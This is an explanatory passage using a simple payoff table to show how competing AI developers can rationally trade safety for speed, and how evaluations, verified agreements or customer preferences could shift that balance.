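Two developers may know exactly how much safety they are giving up and still choose less than either would like. Robert Trager and colleagues have studied this possibility with economic models in which competitors trade safety against performance.

Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. If both do the same, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. Each developer that goes fast also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected cost of d to both companies. The payoffs to one developer are then:

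| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 20 − d |
| Fast | 80 − d | 50 − 2d |

Whatever the rival does, going fast instead of being careful changes a developer's payoff by

30 − d

If d is 20, both developers go fast and get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Neither has misjudged the risks, so telling them again that d is 20 would not change their behaviour.

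An evaluation changes a developer's decision in this example only if it moves the developer's estimate of d across 30. If both developers believed d was 20 and a test showed it was 40, both would become careful. If they believed d was 40 and the test showed it was 20, both would speed up. A safety improvement can also make them speed up. If a new method actually cuts d from 40 to 20, two careful developers will both switch to moving fast, and each one's expected loss from accidents will rise from zero to 40. The table doesn't include losses to anyone else.

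Real competition is more complicated than the example. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic. It may have judged that d was high, since another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Both companies have also said that it would make sense to pace development. An agreement would leave both developers in the example better off, but each would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Published evaluations or outside inspections could help by giving each developer information about its rival's model rather than its own.

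Customers could also change the payoffs. If enough of them could see which developer was careful and preferred to buy from it, a developer that went fast alone might take only 60 of the market and leave 40 to the other. Going fast would then change its payoff by 10 − d, so if d is 20, both developers would do better to be careful.
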